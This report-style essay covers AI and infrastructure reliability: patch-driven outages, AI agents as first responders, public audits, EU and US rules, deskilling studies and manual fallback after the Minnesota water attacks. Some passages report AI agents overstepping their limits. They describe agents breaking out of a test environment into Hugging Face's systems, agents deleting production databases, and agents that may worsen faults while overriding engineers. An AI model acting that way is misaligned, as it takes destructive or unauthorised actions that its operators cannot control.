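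Steinhauer and Shah could both be right. Suppose a bank installs 100 patches a month and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. It can expect about one outage every ten months. If it has to install 1,000 patches a month and tests each one just as carefully, it can expect one a month. That increase comes from the volume of repairs, as Steinhauer suggests. If hurried testing also doubles the risk of each patch, the bank can expect two a month. The additional outage comes from the failure of implementation that Shah describes.

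The bank could avoid some of these outages without leaving the worst flaws open. It could start with flaws that outsiders can reach from the internet, installing each of those patches on a few servers first, and fully test the other patches before installing them. Rolling back a patch is less attractive than most software rollbacks because it also restores the flaw. After a bad patch, the bank may have to choose between a broken service and a vulnerable one, so it would help to prepare another option in advance, such as blocking outside access to the affected part.

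Steinhauer's peak may also take a long time to arrive, because companies use AI to write new software faster as well as to inspect old software, and new code brings new flaws. If the number of urgent patches hasn't fallen by late 2027, calling this a "phase" will look wrong.

Some people doubt that AI had much to do with the November outages. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, quotes Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb, who considers them a decades-old kind of cascading failure. The failures at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration that week have other explanations, a network bug and a router, so grouping them with the banks makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

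### Should agents respond first to outages?

Software companies usually keep an engineer on call around the clock to respond to alarms. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should take over this job and call a person only for novel problems.

Tane argues that companies set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they miss small signs of trouble. An agent can investigate every alarm cheaply, so a company could run thousands of checks instead of fifty and notice, for example, that a service has become 3 per cent slower. The agent would close false alarms and give its reasons. For real faults, it would find the cause and either run an automatic fix or propose a code change, with evidence, for an engineer to accept or reject. If it couldn't find a fix, it would call an engineer and pass on what it had found.

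Tane is building a product that does this, so he has a commercial interest. Anthropic and Salesforce, which both sell AI agents, report that they already work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using the company's own model as the first responder when software builds and releases fail. Salesforce claims that agents have cut the time its teams need to resolve common incidents by 70 to 80 per cent.

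Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, doesn't dispute that agents will fix many routine faults, but objects to Tane's assumption that an agent will recognise its limits and call someone when it can't fix a fault. Hochstein expects that agents will sometimes try to repair such a fault, make it worse and keep trying. Engineers would then arrive late to a problem that was already too hard for the agents, in a system that the agents had changed. They might even have to counter commands that the agents were still issuing.

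Hochstein bases this on a general point about control. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity also makes its behavior harder for people to predict. More capable models may therefore be harder to predict. Hochstein's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were pursuing the goal of the test, but in a way that no reasonable colleague would have chosen.

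Tane and Hochstein agree about common incidents, so figures for those can't settle their disagreement. Suppose a company has 100 faults a month. Engineers fix 97 of them in half an hour each and the other three in two hours each, for 54.5 hours of disruption in total. Agents fix the 97 in five minutes each but make the other three worse, so that those take ten hours each. The total falls to about 38 hours, so the agents appear to be a success. But the longest outage has grown from two hours to ten, which could matter more than the total to a hospital or a bank.

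Tane suggests that sceptics try an agent on their noisiest alarm for two weeks and count how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent missed. The trial is cheap and safe, because the agent only reads data and posts its findings. But it is too easy, because if 99 per cent of those alarms are false, an agent that dismissed every one would agree with the engineers 99 per cent of the time. A better test would include old incidents that took the company's best engineers hours to solve, and planted faults that the agent cannot repair with its tools, to see when it stops and asks for help.

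The earlier tests of the STRATUS repair agents partly support both sides. Failed repairs seemed to make later attempts harder, as Hochstein fears, but the agents did much better once they could undo them. This suggests a compromise in which an agent may investigate freely and make one reversible repair. If the repair fails, the agent undoes it and calls an engineer, who can suspend every agent with a single command. This would sacrifice some of the speed Tane wants, but the engineer would start with the original fault instead of several new ones.

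But it wouldn't keep engineers in practice. Engineers who see only novel faults would deal with few faults overall, and Bainbridge's argument about unused skills applies to them as much as to plant operators. A company could have engineers handle some routine faults, but that would use up some of the time the agents save.

### Vivid cases and missing rates

The Replit and PocketOS deletions spread widely because they made good stories. In both, a named founder posted about the loss as it unfolded, and the agent appeared to confess. An unnoticed error, such as an agent entering the wrong tax code on one invoice in 500, could cost a company more, but reporters wouldn't cover it. They also don't hear about agents whose tokens didn't permit a deletion, so public reports mostly omit the cases in which a safeguard worked.

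News reports also repeat one another, which can look like confirmation. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) drew on the Washington Sun's account of the November outages, as did Slashdot and Tangermann, so all three rest on the same three anonymous sources. Retelling can also introduce errors. Mallett, for instance, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, when Anthropic supplied only the model.

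Different counts of the same events can show opposite trends. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year, according to Walker. Yet it recorded three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the usual five.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases alone, because that requires knowing how many times agents acted on live systems and how many of those actions went wrong, including unpublicised failures. Comparing the danger from agents with the danger from people would require the same figures for engineers, who also delete databases by accident. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

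Hosting companies are in a good position to collect data on reversed deletions. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions customers reverse in that time. If each agent had its own token, Railway could compare the share of agents' deletions that customers reversed with the same share for people's deletions.

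## Audits and legal duties

Railway can count the deletions that its customers reverse, but outsiders can't check that count without seeing the company's records. Auditors get this access when a law grants it or the operator agrees. Lawmakers can also require operators to keep records, supervise their AI and report serious failures. Most public audits so far have examined whether an agency has rules for its AI, and few have tested the AI itself. The European Union has written detailed duties for AI in infrastructure but has postponed them until December 2027.

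### What an audit examines

An auditor checks an operator's conduct against a standard, such as a law, a contract or the operator's own rules. A full audit of embedded AI covers seven subjects, which the table applies to the invented waterworks.

| Subject | What the auditor asks | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Does the list of AI systems include models that came inside purchased equipment? | Purchase records and a site visit |
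| Purpose | What may the dosing model decide, and who agreed to that? | Approval documents and interviews with the shift team |
| Data | Do the training data include floods? | The data, or a description detailed enough to check |
| Performance | Does the model set better doses than the operators did? | The model, or results of tests that the auditor chose |
| Logs | Can staff trace one bad dose from the sensor to the pump? | The original logs |
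| Authority to stop | Can the night shift switch the model off without calling a manager? | Duty rosters and a live drill |
| Vendor contract | Must the vendor disclose faults and allow inspections? | The whole contract |

An auditor can confirm from documents that a waterworks has an AI policy, but has to visit at night to learn whether the operator on duty can stop the dosing. The reliability of documents also depends on who wrote them. An Ontario ministry launched an online identity check that uses facial recognition, but did not address gaps in the vendor's test reports, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

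An auditor's access to an AI system often depends on the contract under which the system was bought. An agency that buys a model without the right to inspect it cannot give its auditor that right. In Australia, the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten state agencies that use AI heavily or could benefit most from it, and found that only one had considered the particular risks of AI in its procurement.

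Privacy law can keep auditors from seeing data even when the operator wants to help. EU law barred the city of Amsterdam from sharing real welfare applicants' records with journalists. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how the journalists instead sent their code and tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only aggregate results. A utility could do the same with data that might help an attacker. The auditor has to trust the officials to run the code unchanged, but could check this by adding invented records whose results the auditor knows.

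### New York City's AI governance

New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli audited how New York City governed its AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The audit sampled four agencies, which handle child welfare, policing, education and buildings. None had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or results of its AI tools, and only the child welfare agency kept detailed records, according to City & State (2023). The buildings department said it used no AI, but it let approved inspectors use AI to examine façades. If an inspector's software missed a crack, the department would be relying on a model it had no record of.

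DiNapoli's office reported in a follow-up on 27 August 2026 that the city had partially implemented all three original recommendations. The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks, but some of these assessments were voluntary and agencies decided for themselves which tools to report. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's unfinished work included setting requirements for approving AI tools and for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

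New York City's new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate AI tools and handle public complaints. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the office was due by June 2026. By late August, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further about the office's work.

These accounts mention no system that was withdrawn because of the audit. All three recommendations concerned policies, so the city could carry them out without changing any model. Better policies may prevent harm later, but the auditors did not measure whether any tool was making mistakes.

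### Risk assessments for US infrastructure

*Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reviews 17 assessments by federal agencies of the risks AI poses to infrastructure such as water and energy. GAO checked each assessment against six activities, such as identifying uses of AI and evaluating the level of risk. All 17 identified uses of AI, but none fully covered all six activities.

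None of the 17 agencies measured both how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do. Ranking risks requires both figures. Suppose one AI fault costs $100,000 every year, while another costs $50 million once in 50 years. The second costs ten times as much on average, $1 million a year, but someone who knew only how often each occurs would probably give priority to the first. Ten agencies also failed to connect any safeguards to the risks they had found, and the other seven did so only in part, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says*.

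The agencies had some excuse, because they had only 90 days and incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). GAO's David Hinchman told the trade publication MeriTalk that they also had little historical data on how AI affects infrastructure.

DHS agreed to improve the guidance quickly. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open because the government had paused related work during a wider review of infrastructure policy. Completion was expected by 31 March 2027. GAO reviewed agencies' paperwork and did not test any utility's AI. No operator had to change or withdraw a system as a result of the review.

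### Amsterdam's withdrawn model

After its own tests, Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications. The city had intended it to replace the caseworker who decides which applications to send to investigators. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant and was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

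In 2022 the city found that applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as applicants with Western nationalities. Data scientists reweighted the training data, after which Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, approved the project. A council representing welfare recipients opposed it, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

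The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023, while a person reviewed each one separately. Smart Check flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women and Dutch nationals now more likely to be wrongly flagged. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to Lighthouse, the whole project ended in autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

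If 3 per cent of the applications were fraudulent, the pilot contained about 48 such cases, too few to compare the model precisely with the caseworkers. The project's manager wanted another year of testing. Stopping the pilot also returned the work to caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Still, the live pilot exposed problems that the earlier tests and expert approvals had missed.

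A waterworks could copy three features of the trial. The city had measured the existing human process so it could compare the model with it, it had defined success beforehand, and an official had the authority to stop the trial. Other governments have done less. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested its own welfare model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

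### Audits of transport bodies and utilities

Queensland's transport department uses AI to find drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives unusually full figures for human review of the AI's output in 2024. The AI made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to reviewers at the vendor, who sent 137,000 to the state revenue office. Two people there checked each possible offence, and the office issued 114,000 fines.

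The vendor's reviewers therefore rejected about 95 per cent of what the AI flagged, and the revenue office rejected about 17 per cent of the rest, so neither group was approving everything out of habit. However, their job was easier than that of most overseers, because they could judge each case from a photograph and nothing dangerous happened while they looked.

The figures also leave out any offences the AI missed among the 205.7 million assessments it set aside. A missed offence in traffic enforcement means one driver escapes a fine, but a similar error at a waterworks could let contaminated water go undetected. An auditor there would therefore need to test a sample of the readings that raised no alarm.

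The auditors found that the department had no central list of its AI systems and had not fully assessed the ethical risks of the cameras. It also lacked adequate controls on QChat, a chat assistant with about 3,000 users in the department. The auditors made seven recommendations to various parts of the government, which agreed to all of them. None of the recommendations was to withdraw a system.

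New South Wales has similar seatbelt cameras, and its auditors presented them as a good example. At least three people review each potential offence before anyone receives a penalty. The auditors were less satisfied with AI projects in general. Of the 15 they selected, four had gone ahead without a cyber risk assessment, and two had gone ahead without the state's AI assessment because those two predated it. Agencies have until 30 June 2027 to carry out the assessments they need. The audit office's work plan for 2026 to 2029 includes a broader performance audit of AI.

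None of these auditors tested AI that controls pumps, valves or breakers. When auditors examine a utility's control equipment, the public may not see the results. The inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal power utility, audited access to systems at TVA's gas sites. The office made eight recommendations but withheld the details for security reasons. The audit was not about AI, but an auditor would have the same reason to withhold a finding that an AI controller had no working stop command.

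### Public registers and what they miss

A public register lets outsiders see which AI systems a government uses. TVA publishes one, the *Consolidated Artificial Intelligence Inventory*, under federal rules. A register is useful only if it is reasonably complete, and checks have found large gaps.

New York State asked its agencies to report any AI that could "directly impact the public". Only 13 of roughly 100 did so, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The other agencies may have no such AI, but critics worry that the guidelines are too ambiguous to tell. In New South Wales, all ten agencies had internal registers, but four listed only AI that had been through the state's assessment. Those four registers would omit any project that skipped the assessment, even though such a project may need more attention than those listed. iTnews' *NSW auditor* reports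 that an earlier audit there found 357 AI tools across 21 of 26 large agencies.

Register entries can also be wrong. In an audit of DHS, GAO recommended that the department verify the accuracy of its AI inventory entries. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register described the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. The pilot did not support either claim. Including the date and source of each performance claim in a register would help readers tell forecasts from results.

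An auditor can estimate how much a register leaves out by making a second list independently. Suppose a utility's register has 50 AI systems, and the auditor finds 40 in purchase records. If 20 are on both lists, the register has captured half of the systems the auditor found. The likely total is:

50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100

This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. AI that arrived in a routine software update may be missing from both, in which case the true total is higher.

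### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) places its heaviest operating duties on AI that it classes as high-risk. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that this class includes safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. The Act allows fully automated operation as long as people can oversee it. The table uses "vendor" and "operator" for what the Act calls the provider and the deployer.

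| Duty | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically. Vendor and operator each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | The vendor designs the system so that people can interpret its output, override it and halt it in a safe state. The operator assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Monitoring and suspension | The operator follows the vendor's instructions and watches the system. If it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the operator suspends it and informs the vendor and the authorities |
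| Incident reporting | The operator informs the vendor immediately, then the authorities. The vendor must report within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest incidents |

Operators can safely comply with the duty to suspend an AI system only if they can manage without it. A waterworks whose staff can no longer dose chemicals by hand would have to choose between running a suspect model and cutting off the town's water, so it needs a manual fallback that staff have practised.

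Incident reports will leave out many useful cases. The vendor must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of infrastructure operations within two days. Deaths, serious injuries and serious damage to property or the environment also count as serious incidents. If an operator at a water utility notices a dangerous chemical dose and corrects it before anyone drinks the water, the Act probably doesn't require a report, although other utilities with the same model would want to know.

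It can also be hard to tell whether a system is a safety component. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One example it gives is water pressure monitoring. A model that closes the outlet valve when the water is cloudy would fit this description. The dosing model is more doubtful because, although a wrong dose could make people ill, the plant can't treat water without dosing it. A vendor has a reason to prefer that its model not count as a safety component, since it would then avoid the duties.

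Vendors of AI for infrastructure normally check their own compliance before sale, with no outside assessor. The public also learns less about these systems than about other high-risk AI. Vendors register them with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. Operators don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and people have no right under the Act to an explanation of a decision based on the system's output. Security is a reason to keep the location of a vulnerable controller out of a database, but it is a weaker reason to hide that a utility uses AI at all. TVA discloses that it does.

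None of these duties for high-risk AI apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Systems in service before the relevant date are largely exempt until someone changes their design significantly, though public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030. A private water company could therefore run an older dosing model for years without meeting the new requirements.

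### The Machinery Regulation

Factories will face new rules sooner. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus delayed the AI Act's duties for products but left this date in place, so for at least 18 months the regulation will be the main EU law on learned models in new machines.

An outside body must assess a safety function before sale if the function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve. This is stricter than the AI Act's treatment of infrastructure, where vendors can assess their own systems. A camera model that stops a robot when it recognises a worker could need this outside assessment. A model that only chooses where the robot grips would not need it under this rule, because it does not perform a safety function.

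Machines that operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The regulation governs machines as manufacturers sell them, so it will have little effect on robot cells already in use unless someone substantially modifies them.

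### Rules in the United States

Private and municipal utilities in the United States have no federal duties equivalent to those in the AI Act, and mostly rely on the voluntary guidance described earlier. Federal agencies have stricter rules under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which requires them to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it falls short of minimum practices.

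State and city rules are uneven. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, a much weaker requirement than a duty to monitor the system and suspend it when necessary. New York City requires employers to commission yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. State auditors examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and found it weak, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Audit requirements may achieve little if no authority checks compliance.

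### Do oversight mandates work?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but research shows that people mostly can't.

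Green argues that a law requiring human oversight makes matters worse in two ways. It lets a government introduce a flawed algorithm while reassuring the public that a person is in charge. When the algorithm causes harm, it also shifts the blame onto that person, who could not have prevented it, and away from the officials and vendors who chose the algorithm. Green would instead require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

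The experiments on automation bias support Green's doubts about a lone reviewer. But reviewers in Queensland rejected millions of the AI's suggestions, which is evidence against a general claim that people can't check an AI's output. Those reviewers had time, a clear question and evidence they could see for themselves. A law that only requires "a human in the loop" doesn't provide any of these.

Defenders of mandates can reply that a law may specify the conditions for effective oversight. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and vendors to make them aware of automation bias. Sharma and Pursiainen add that operators need substantial investment in simulation, exercises and experience. They also cite ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on whether people can observe an AI system, take control of it in time and verify beforehand that they can. An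 operator working under all these conditions has a much better chance of stopping a bad dose than an official who signs off a risk score.

The AI Act is weakest on testing. It requires suitable people and a working way to stop the system, but doesn't expressly require an operator to measure how many errors those people catch. Green's demand for evidence before a system is used would fill this gap. Amsterdam came close to meeting that demand by testing its model against its caseworkers before relying on it. But the city told elected council members about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, so they had little chance to review the case for it.

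Green was also writing about government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, where an official may be the last protection. In a waterworks, an automatic shut-off can protect the town when the operator misses a fault, so oversight does not have to be perfect to be worth requiring. A regulator could ask the waterworks to plant false recommendations in its training simulator each year and report how many the staff caught, how long they took, and whether the shut-off would have worked for the ones they missed.

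## Field studies and surveys of operators' skills

An operator who suspends an AI has to run the service without it. Researchers in medicine and aviation have measured whether people can still work without automation. For waterworks and factories, the best evidence comes from cyberattacks that took automation away without warning.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can advise the doctor by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who regularly used such AI became worse at working without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used the date of each examination to decide whether AI would be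 available, as Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Nineteen doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before they started using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

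However, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 at the same time, and Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reports the objection that the extra workload could explain the drop. AI usually raises detection, but according to Scimex, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations they did with AI, which is lower than their rate before they had any AI. The later patients may therefore have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall had nothing to do with skill.

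A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

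| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one is possible and the two studies counted different growths. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

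AI might help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But they compared only six people, too few to tell whether the training or differences in ability explained the results.

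The Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI after it was introduced. Operators at a plant with closed-loop dosing may go months without setting a dose, so their skills could fade more. But an endoscopist searches an image for something visible, while an operator has to predict how the water will respond over the next hour, so the colonoscopy figures can't be used to estimate how fast operators lose skill.

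### Pilots and plant operators

Studies of airline pilots are closer to control room work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

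Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) found in *The Relationship between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots* that pilots' control of airspeed was related to how much they had flown by hand recently. Outside aviation, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined earlier studies in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* and found that people lose cognitive skills more readily than physical ones.

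An operator who takes over from a dosing model mainly needs to know the state of the plant, choose the next step and spot a bad sensor. These are the cognitive skills that staff are most likely to have forgotten, and a drill that only tests whether they can open a valve by hand would miss them. Pilots have regular simulator training and tests, which many waterworks can't offer, so control room operators may do worse than pilots.

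Direct evidence on water operators is mostly anecdotal. In Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, Mike Karl recalls a night in 2003 when a storage tank overflowed because a faulty level sensor failed to signal the pumps to stop. The alarm appeared on a screen nobody was watching, and a homeowner phoned to report the noise. Karl had been in the job less than six months, and the operations manager was also new. They had to decide how long the pumps could stay off without endangering water pressure and the reserve for firefighting. They found construction documents but nothing that explained the tank's operating levels. The system contained no AI, and the main problem was that they had never had the knowledge they needed, not that they lacked practice.

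### The water attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted the controls of more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 100 systems nationwide that month.

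These were attacks on conventional controllers, not failures of AI. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains that the attackers reached the controllers over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. This left staff unable to monitor some of their equipment and, in some cases, to control it.

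Several cities have described how they coped. Braham's mayor, Nate George, did so in an online statement that The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted, and later gave details in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Plymouth's public works director spoke to the local broadcaster CCX Media for *One Week Later* (2026), and the City of Maple Plain (2026) issued a statement.

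| City | What the attack affected | What staff did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham | The well and treatment plant | Isolated the system, restored a backup and ran the plant on site | Restarted in about 90 minutes; still on manual operation on 4 August |
| Plymouth | 14 sewage pumping stations and pressure readings from two water towers | Disconnected the controls from public networks and ran everything by hand | Systems running again by 4 August, with manual checks continuing |
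| Maple Plain | Parts of the drinking water system | Followed existing contingency procedures | Local emergency from 27 to 29 July |

Accounts differ on how long Braham's water system was interrupted. WNOV (2026) reports that the water was back by Monday night, which could mean a much longer interruption than the mayor's figure of 90 minutes. Either way, residents had water from the tower, which usually holds about two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Plymouth had less time to respond. Its pumping stations failed at about 12:30 a.m., and sewage could have backed up into basements if nobody had noticed.

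Local controls also helped. Kevin Stahl, Braham's city administrator, told WNOV that someone had to be inside the plant to change the chemical feed rates. This requirement presumably kept the attackers from changing the doses, and it meant that staff were used to adjusting the equipment in person.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept operating by switching to manual control. The FBI and EPA also received reports of flooding and lost pressure at some utilities. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, describes a brief boil-water notice in Clayton County, Georgia, after a pumping station failed. The two agencies list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly the attacks affected each utility.

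Manual operation is hard to sustain with a small staff. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes more than four full-time workers (168 hours a week), and Braham's public works department has two people. When ransomware hit the water plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, in September 2024, the city paid overtime and brought in retired and outside operators to staff the plant day and night. Cowley Post's *City details efforts to fully recover from cyber attack* lists $105,201 for servers, software and technical support and $58,550 for investigators, lawyers and communications with the attackers. Neither figure includes the extra wages, so the cost of running the plant by hand is unknown.

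These cases are encouraging, but losing an AI could be harder. The staff in Minnesota mostly had to operate the pump on site instead of remotely, and they already knew when it should run. If an AI has been choosing the doses for years, staff who lose it will have to choose the doses themselves as well as operate the equipment.

### Norsk Hydro in 2019

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro found that some of its staff had lost the manual skills they needed. Early on 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through its office computers, and the company shut down all its network links and servers. The attack did not involve AI. Most factories could keep running at first because their production equipment was not directly connected to the shared IT system, but they had no access to order books or customer lists.

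In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Halvor Molland, a senior vice president at Hydro, says that some machines "had been so thoroughly automated" that nobody in the workforce had run them manually. Retired workers came back to help. Molland thinks newspapers exaggerated when they wrote that pensioners had saved Hydro, but the company concluded that it had removed too many buttons and should restore some manual controls.

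Printed orders kept a factory in Lichtervelde, Belgium, running almost normally after a cyber-attack on Hydro. A sales manager there distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday morning. The attack came on a Tuesday, so the printouts were up to date. In Hamburg, staff relied on printed lists of 16,000 spare parts, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. Staff at other sites searched wastepaper baskets for customer data.

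Instead of going back to paper, Hydro's IT team in Denmark built a simpler system. They bought a server and 25 computers, wrote a new program for the shop floor and taught staff at four plants to use it. Police in St. Paul also improvised during a cyberattack on the city in July 2025, sometimes using radios instead of laptops, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul finds low-tech workarounds to keep city running through cyberattack response* (2025).

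Hydro's output during the fallback varied widely across the company. According to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*, Extruded Solutions, the division that shapes aluminium, was running at about half its normal capacity on the first Friday and later at 70 to 80 per cent in most of its units; its building products unit almost stopped. Hydro says its other divisions produced close to normal amounts, but with much more manual work. Molland says most of the group worked without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. The first week cost an estimated NOK 300 to 350 million, about 40 per cent of the eventual total of roughly NOK 800 million.

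### What a fallback drill tests

In a fallback drill, staff deliberately run the service without its automation. Hydro had practised for a cyberattack and had detailed plans, but had not imagined one on the scale of the attack it suffered. A drill that only checked whether everyone answered the phone would not have revealed that nobody could run the machines.

A waterworks could test its dosing staff by switching off the model's recommendations and giving the crew a sample of muddy river water. An observer would time how long they took to reach a suitable dose and note whether they could find the procedure with the network down. The drill should last through a shift change, so that one crew must explain the state of the plant to the next. It should end with staff returning control to the AI, because an outdated setting or a corrupted backup could cause a second failure. The FBI and EPA similarly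 advise checking a controller's backup for malicious changes before restoring it.

Rules on how often to practise manual operation vary widely. The FBI and EPA recommend that utilities practise it and routinely test their backups, but they set no interval. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to review their emergency response plans at least every five years, but it doesn't require a manual drill. Braham, with about 1,700 residents, is too small for the law to apply.

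Grid operators in North America have a stricter rule, NERC's standard EOP-008, which requires the main control centres to test their backup arrangements every year, time the changeover and run on the backup for at least two hours. The backup is a second control centre with its own computers, so passing the test doesn't show that staff could manage with less automation. An annual test may also miss most of the staff. If a control room has five crews and only the crew on duty takes part, each crew will practise about once every five years.

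Nobody has established how often operators of an AI-run plant should practice manual control. A utility could estimate its own interval by letting different crews go one, three and six months without practice, then giving them all the same simulated storm. If the six-month crews responded much more slowly than the others, the utility would have a reason to schedule more practice.

### Surveys of firms that use AI

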